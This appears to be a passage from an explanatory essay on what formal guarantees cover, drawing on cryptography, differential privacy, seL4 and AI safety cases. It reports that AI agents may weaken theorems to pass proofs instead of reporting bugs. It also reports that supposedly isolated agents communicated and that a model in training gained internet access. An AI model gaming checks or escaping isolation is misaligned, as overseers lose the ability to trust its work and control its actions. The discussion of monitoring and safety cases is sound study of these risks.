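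A translation can also be true but trivial. A continuous function on a closed, bounded range has a highest value, so there is some point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a mistranslation that reverses the order, saying that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. That is true of any function, because each point can serve as its own example. Lean accepts both versions, and the paper notes that a successful proof can't show which one someone meant.

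Similar errors occur in program specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of specifications that language models wrote for programs in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Some accepted wrong outputs, others rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of reporting a bug.

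AI-written models of software may also describe a different program from the one they are meant to model. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems to model eleven real pieces of software, including programs that keep copies of data consistent across many computers. They recorded what the real software did and checked whether the model allowed the same sequence of events. This tests whether the model is a sound overapproximation, but only for the recorded runs. A model that allowed everything would pass this test, so they also checked that each model had the safety properties expected of the real system.

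The AI systems did well on small components, such as a lock that lets only one process use a resource at a time, and poorly on large ones. Tolmach and Klaus report that the leading models' specifications scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the real code. Researchers also asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used data store. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd, since it largely reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying method.

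Another AI-written model, of the coordination software ZooKeeper, miscounted votes. When a ZooKeeper server changes its vote in a leader election, the real code replaces the old vote with the new one, but the model kept both. A proof about the model would therefore have covered elections that can't happen in ZooKeeper.

AI systems have improved since some of these tests, so the error rates are probably lower now. Software also allows a simple check, in which engineers run the program and an executable version of the model on the same inputs millions of times and compare the results. But the dosing agent's engineers can compare their river model only with days that have already occurred, and they can't cause an algal bloom to test it.

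### Hardness assumptions in cryptography

Even when the code is correct and the specification is faithful, a cryptographic proof usually depends on a *hardness assumption*, which is that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time.

A common way to agree on a secret key shows why. Alice and Bob publicly choose the numbers 5 and 23. Alice picks a secret number, 3, and sends Bob the remainder when $5^3$ is divided by 23, which is 10. Bob picks 7 and sends 17, the remainder for $5^7$. Alice raises 17 to the power 3, Bob raises 10 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper sees 10 and 17 but needs one of the secret numbers, or some shortcut, to find 14. With numbers this small, she can try every possibility. Real systems use far larger numbers, or points on a curve, and rely on nobody having a fast enough method to find the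 key.

A security proof usually takes the form of a *reduction*, which shows how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into a solution of the hard problem. Suppose the protocol runs about a million times, or $2^{20}$, and the reduction has to guess which run the attacker will break. It guesses correctly once in $2^{20}$ attempts, so

$$\Pr(\text{attacker breaks the protocol}) \le 2^{20} \cdot \Pr(\text{someone solves the problem}),$$

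where both probabilities assume roughly the same amount of computing. If the chance of solving the problem is at most $2^{-100}$, the chance of breaking the protocol is at most $2^{-80}$.

A better algorithm for the problem can weaken the guarantee by a known amount or void it. If the algorithm raises the chance of solving the problem to $2^{-60}$, the bound becomes $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. If it raises the chance to $2^{-20}$, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. A proof checker would still accept the reduction in either case, because the proof is still valid.

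Proving these problems hard would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture nobody has proved, so cryptographers rely instead on the failure of many able people to solve them. This evidence is limited to the attackers who happened to try, just as a record of days without an algal bloom is limited to the conditions on those days. A monitor wouldn't help much either, since an attacker who can decrypt messages has every reason to hide it.

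On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A library with a machine-checked proof that it implements an affected algorithm correctly would have the same weakness as a library without a proof.

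The companies named no algorithm and didn't publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the discovery weakens the affected guarantees or voids them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, however, the agency and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

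The announcement establishes that mathematical assumptions behind deployed cryptography had always been weaker than the people relying on them believed. It also shows that a record of failed attacks becomes less informative when a new kind of attacker appears. The companies say cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but until recently none of those attempts were made by such capable AI. The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but two separate successes make it more likely that others will follow.

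A false hardness assumption also affects far more systems than a false assumption about one river. An algal bloom makes the model wrong at one waterworks, but thousands of programs may depend on the same mathematical problem being hard, and a single discovery can affect them all on the same day.

Both companies plan to move their own systems to the US government's post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect these standards, which rest on different mathematics. But the security of these standards also depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and switching can't protect messages that an attacker recorded before the switch and can decrypt later.

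Designers can make a promise depend on two assumptions so that it fails only if both are false. Signal's handshake, one of the parts that Chaudhuri and colleagues verified, derives each key from both an older elliptic-curve method and a post-quantum one. An attacker who can break only one of them still can't compute the key. In Signal's published design, though, the handshake relies on elliptic curves alone to confirm who is at the other end. If someone could break elliptic-curve cryptography, recorded conversations would stay secret, but the attacker could impersonate people in new ones.

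## How to state what a guarantee does not cover

A Signal user who hears that a computer has checked the app's encryption might assume that the proof covers group chats, but it doesn't. Even a true description of a proof can mislead the public. Privacy researchers have studied this problem with surveys, because companies and governments have been describing differential privacy to the public for years.

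### What people expect from differential privacy

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 published descriptions of differential privacy, mostly from companies and news outlets, for *I need a better description* (2021). They sorted them into six themes and used one short text to represent each. One text calls differential privacy the "gold standard", another names companies that use it, and a third states that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset".

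Most of the 76 descriptions didn't explain where noise is added. In the *central model*, an organisation collects exact records and adds noise only to what it publishes. In the *local model*, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, as in randomised response. The central model protects people from readers of the published statistics, but a hacker who breaks into the organisation or police with a court order can still get the exact records.

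In one survey, 1,216 people imagined being asked for their salary or medical records and chose the kinds of disclosure they would want to know more about before deciding. In another, 1,208 people imagined the same requests. Most read one of the six texts, a control group read none, and all judged whether each disclosure could happen. The last column of the table shows how much the "almost no risk" text multiplied the odds that a person felt safe from each disclosure.

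| Who or what might reveal the data | People who cared | Possible in the central model? | Change in odds of feeling safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other organisations that receive the data | 60.3% | Yes | × 2.27 |
| The organisation that asked for it | 55.3% | Yes | × 1.43 (not significant) |
| Hackers | 52.1% | Yes | × 2.58 |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 43.5% | Yes | × 2.46 |
| Published charts | 40.8% | No | × 2.40 |
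| Police with a court order | 39.8% | Yes | × 1.86 |

If 20 percent of people felt safe from hackers without the text, multiplying the odds by 2.58 would raise that to 39 percent. Of the five expectations the text significantly raised, only the one about published charts was correct in the central model. Charts were also near the bottom of people's concerns.

Cummings and colleagues tested 36 combinations of text and disclosure without correcting for the number of tests, but 18 results were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. A more serious limitation is that the respondents were online workers making imaginary decisions. The third column also describes a typical system, but some organisations use the central model specifically to restrict their own analysts.

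None of the six texts made people significantly more willing to share their data. Cummings and colleagues suggest that a text often raised expectations about disclosures that the reader didn't care about. The first survey also found that people who worried about the police or other organisations were more willing to share when told there was no risk, but not significantly more willing when told the risk was low. Organisations therefore have an incentive to make absolute promises, even when their mathematics supports only comparative ones.

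### Giving the odds instead of ε

Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (*What Are the Chances?*, 2023) tested whether people could understand the comparative promise when told what a particular ε means. Their survey of 963 people included a scenario about a manager's performance review. Some people read how many of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe they had given a certain answer, first if they didn't take part and then if they did. Others also saw these numbers as rows of icons, and a third group saw only sample reports with noise added.

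Suppose the manager knows everyone else's answers and sees a count with Laplace noise. He concludes that an employee complained if the published figure is closer to the count that includes her complaint than to the count without it. At ε = 0.5, he would conclude this from 39 of 100 possible reports if she stayed out, and from 61 if she took part and complained. At ε = 0.1 the numbers are 48 and 52, and at ε = 5 they are 4 and 96. An employee who has never heard of ε can see from these numbers that the system with ε = 5 offers her almost no protection.

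People who saw the odds understood the risk better than those who saw sample reports. They were also more likely to feel they had enough information than people who read an earlier explanation that didn't mention ε. But no format meaningfully improved people's sense that they understood the protection, so an organisation can't find out whether its explanation works just by asking readers if they feel informed. People were less willing to share when ε was higher, which suggests that they used the numbers.

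These explanations compare taking part with staying out, which is the choice a person actually has. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that an earlier study by Franzen and others used a baseline in which nobody collects any data. The choice of baseline raises the same dispute as Dalenius's definition, and a reader who doesn't know the baseline behind a number can easily misread it.

Even well-presented odds depend on a model of the data. At ε = 0.1, a calculation that treats records as independent would give Bob odds of 48 without his record and 52 with it. But the ten people in his household are either all infected or all uninfected, so if Bob is infected, the correct numbers are 68 and 70. A reader given the first pair would wrongly conclude that the attacker can do little better than guess.

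### What to disclose besides ε

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) for people who have to judge promises such as a software vendor's guarantee that it will be impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The guidelines arrange the relevant factors in a pyramid. The strength of the mathematical guarantee is at the top, and it depends on practical matters lower down, such as who holds the raw data.

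One factor is the *unit of privacy*, which is the data that one of the two data sets compared in the definition has and the other lacks. Suppose a hospital promises ε = 0.1 with a single visit as the unit. By group privacy, a patient with 50 visits then has a privacy loss of up to 5. An attacker's belief about her could rise from 50 percent to 99.3 percent. A reader who assumed that the unit was a person would expect it to rise to at most 52.5 percent.

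The evaluator also needs to know the *trust model*, which specifies who sees the data before noise is added. OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains that adding noise on each person's own device protects people who don't trust the organisation, but makes the results less accurate. For example, with 10,000 people and ε = ln 3, randomised response gives a typical error of about 87 in the count, compared with about 1.3 for a trusted curator using Laplace noise. An organisation that quotes its accuracy from one model and its protection from the other is claiming a combination that neither model provides.

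NIST also warns that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data from hackers, and that noise has a bigger effect on small groups. A typical error of 14 cases hardly matters in a count of 3,000 patients, but it could make a count of 20 useless. The privacy guarantee is equally strong for both counts, so stating only ε wouldn't reveal the problem.

### A published list of assumptions

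The developers of seL4 state unusually plainly what their proofs leave out. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do. The developers have proved that its code matches a specification and that it protects data from unauthorised changes and disclosure. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions these proofs depend on in ordinary technical language.

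Some items are code that the proof does not verify. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors are correct, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the system. Other items concern the hardware. Some devices can write directly to memory, so a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The developers tell engineers to verify the software that controls such devices or contain it with a verified component.

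The most candid item concerns *side channels*, indirect routes such as timing through which secrets can leak. The proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware model includes every such route, and the developers write, "We know this not to be the case." They explain that the proof rules out leaks through the routes in the model but doesn't cover timing. The proofs of correct behaviour and protection from unauthorised changes don't use this assumption, they say, so those still hold. A reader can therefore work out which guarantees remain, which they couldn't do from a general warning that no system is perfectly secure.

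seL4's developers also publish a list of verified configurations, because they haven't proved every property for every type of processor. SP1's announcement of 62 verified instructions, by contrast, gave readers no way to know that eleven lacked complete and correct proofs.

The list includes "the hardware works correctly" as a single item, but hardware can fail in many ways, including from cosmic rays, which the developers say no proof could prevent. They also give no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much risk each assumption adds. Omitting them may be reasonable for a kernel that runs on many different machines, but the operator of a particular machine could estimate those risks and would need somewhere to record the evidence.

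### Safety cases

Aviation and nuclear engineers record such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start with an overall claim and divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, which may be a proof, a test or an expert's judgement. They attach each assumption to the step that relies on it. They also look for *defeaters*, reasons a step might fail even if its evidence is genuine, and either answer them or record them as unresolved.

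The dosing agent's safety case could make one claim for each of the three terms in the bound for a monitored system. The theorem supports the first claim, while records and trials support the other two, which cover late alarms and failed backups. One defeater for the claim about late alarms is that the engineers tested the alarm only on past algal blooms, and a new pollutant might act faster. If the alarm came in time on 50 percent of abnormal days instead of 95 percent, the bound would rise from one unsafe day in 690 to one in about 180.

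AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to predict.

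OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The company acknowledges that during research it can't yet rely on training alone to make a model behave as intended, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

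A safety case that assumes agents are isolated from one another has to state which of its claims depend on that assumption. Suppose a developer tests one agent and argues that a thousand agents will be no more capable of harm, because they can't communicate. If they can, the test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim about a thousand agents. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been able to communicate.

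OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one failure need not cause harm. If each of three layers fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If a single cause can defeat all three, the chance could be as high as one in 100. The safety case should therefore list independence as an assumption, with its own evidence and defeaters.

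A statement of what a guarantee does not cover should also include the time it takes to respond to a failure. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is an improvement, but most of the delay in September probably came before anyone gave the order, so the time from the failure to the halt is a more useful figure for a safety case.

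### Rewriting "the dosing agent is proven safe"

That sentence could mean almost anything, because it doesn't define "safe" or mention the river. The waterworks could replace it with the following statement, in which the version numbers are as invented as the agent:

> The waterworks estimates that dosing agent 2.3 will cause no more than about one unsafe day every two years. A day is unsafe if chlorine in water leaving the works falls below 0.2 or rises above 4.0 milligrams per litre at any moment. The estimate does not cover chlorine at household taps, by-products of chlorine or other contaminants. The waterworks has proved that on any day when the river matches river model 7, the chance of an unsafe dose is at most one in a million, which adds up to about 0.04 percent over a year of such days. The proof covers an attacker who knows how the agent works and can falsify one of the three chlorine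 sensors, but not one who can falsify two sensors or change the software. On about one day in 100 the river does not match the model, and safety then depends on an alarm and on the operators' usual schedule. Nearly all the estimated risk comes from those days. This statement expires after a year, after any change to the agent or the model, or once the alarm has sounded on ten days.

A table of conditions would accompany it:

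| Condition | Effect if it is false | How the waterworks would find out |
|---|---|---|
| The river consumes between 0.5 and 3.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre | The proved figure is void for that day | Hourly comparison of predicted and measured chlorine, in time on an estimated 95% of such days |
| Nobody overrides the agent's dose | The proved figure is void for that day | The pump's log, immediately |
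| Attackers falsify at most one sensor | The proved figure is void until someone repairs the sensors | A daily sample taken by hand, so up to a day late |
| Equipment faults are as rare as the maker's tests suggest | The proved figure weakens; if all of it comes from such faults, ten times as many would make it one in 100,000 | Maintenance records, over several years |
| The alarm gives timely warning on 95% of abnormal days | The estimate weakens; at 50%, it is about two unsafe days a year | Experience of more abnormal days |
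| The proof checker and the model of the agent's computer are correct | The proved figure is void every day | Possibly never, though a second proof checker would help |

The statement starts with the estimate because readers may remember only one number, and the proved figure would make the water seem far safer than it is. The estimate is less certain than the proved figure and depends on judgements about the alarm and the backup, but it also covers abnormal days, when the town still drinks the water.

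The first condition limits chlorine consumption rather than listing its causes. A list might include algae and storm runoff but leave out ammonia from a factory. A limit on consumption covers all three, and the waterworks can check it without knowing which one is responsible. The limit doesn't cover a pollutant that is harmful without consuming chlorine, so the statement explicitly excludes other contaminants. Bengio and colleagues' list of what their predictor theorem doesn't cover has a similar purpose.

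The waterworks could also promise that the agent never orders more than 4.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre. This cap needs no model of the river, but it doesn't prevent the agent from using too little, so the waterworks would still need the estimate.

### Whether anyone reads the caveats

An obvious objection is that hardly anyone will read all this. The World Privacy Forum (2024) raised a similar concern about a draft of NIST's guidelines, that terms such as "query model" and "privacy loss budget" may lose their precise meaning for some policymakers. The surveys partly support this objection. Cummings and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Xiong and others in which differential privacy did make people more willing to share sensitive data. The researchers made participants reread a description they had misunderstood, which is help the public doesn't get with a company's web page,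 and excluded those who still misunderstood it.

But the surveys are better evidence against vague descriptions than against disclosure. The short "almost no risk" text misled people about hackers and the police, while the odds-based explanations, which were also short, improved understanding. *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends stating the implications explicitly and concretely. For specialists, *We Need a Standard* (2025) proposes a standard label for differentially private systems, based on interviews with experts who agreed that the label should include ε and related measures of privacy loss.

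Ordering the caveats by how much risk they account for reduces the problem. A resident who reads only the first two paragraphs of the dosing agent's statement will know where nearly all the risk comes from, and can leave the proof checker to an auditor. One careful auditor can protect a whole town, and AI can help with the reading, as it did when Hicks examined the assumptions of SP1's theorems. But the ordering depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates, and it can't account for a danger nobody has thought of.

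A long list can also protect the developer more than the public. After an accident, the waterworks could point to the row about falsified sensors and argue that it had warned everyone. So each condition needs a named person who must act when it fails, and the software should enforce as many conditions as possible, because that works even if nobody has read the statement. The agent can refuse to start if its version differs from the one in the proof, and hand control to the operators' schedule when the alarm sounds or the statement expires. Software can't decide whether 0.2 milligrams per litre is enough to protect the town, or whether the statement should have covered household taps, so people still have to read those parts and be able to object.
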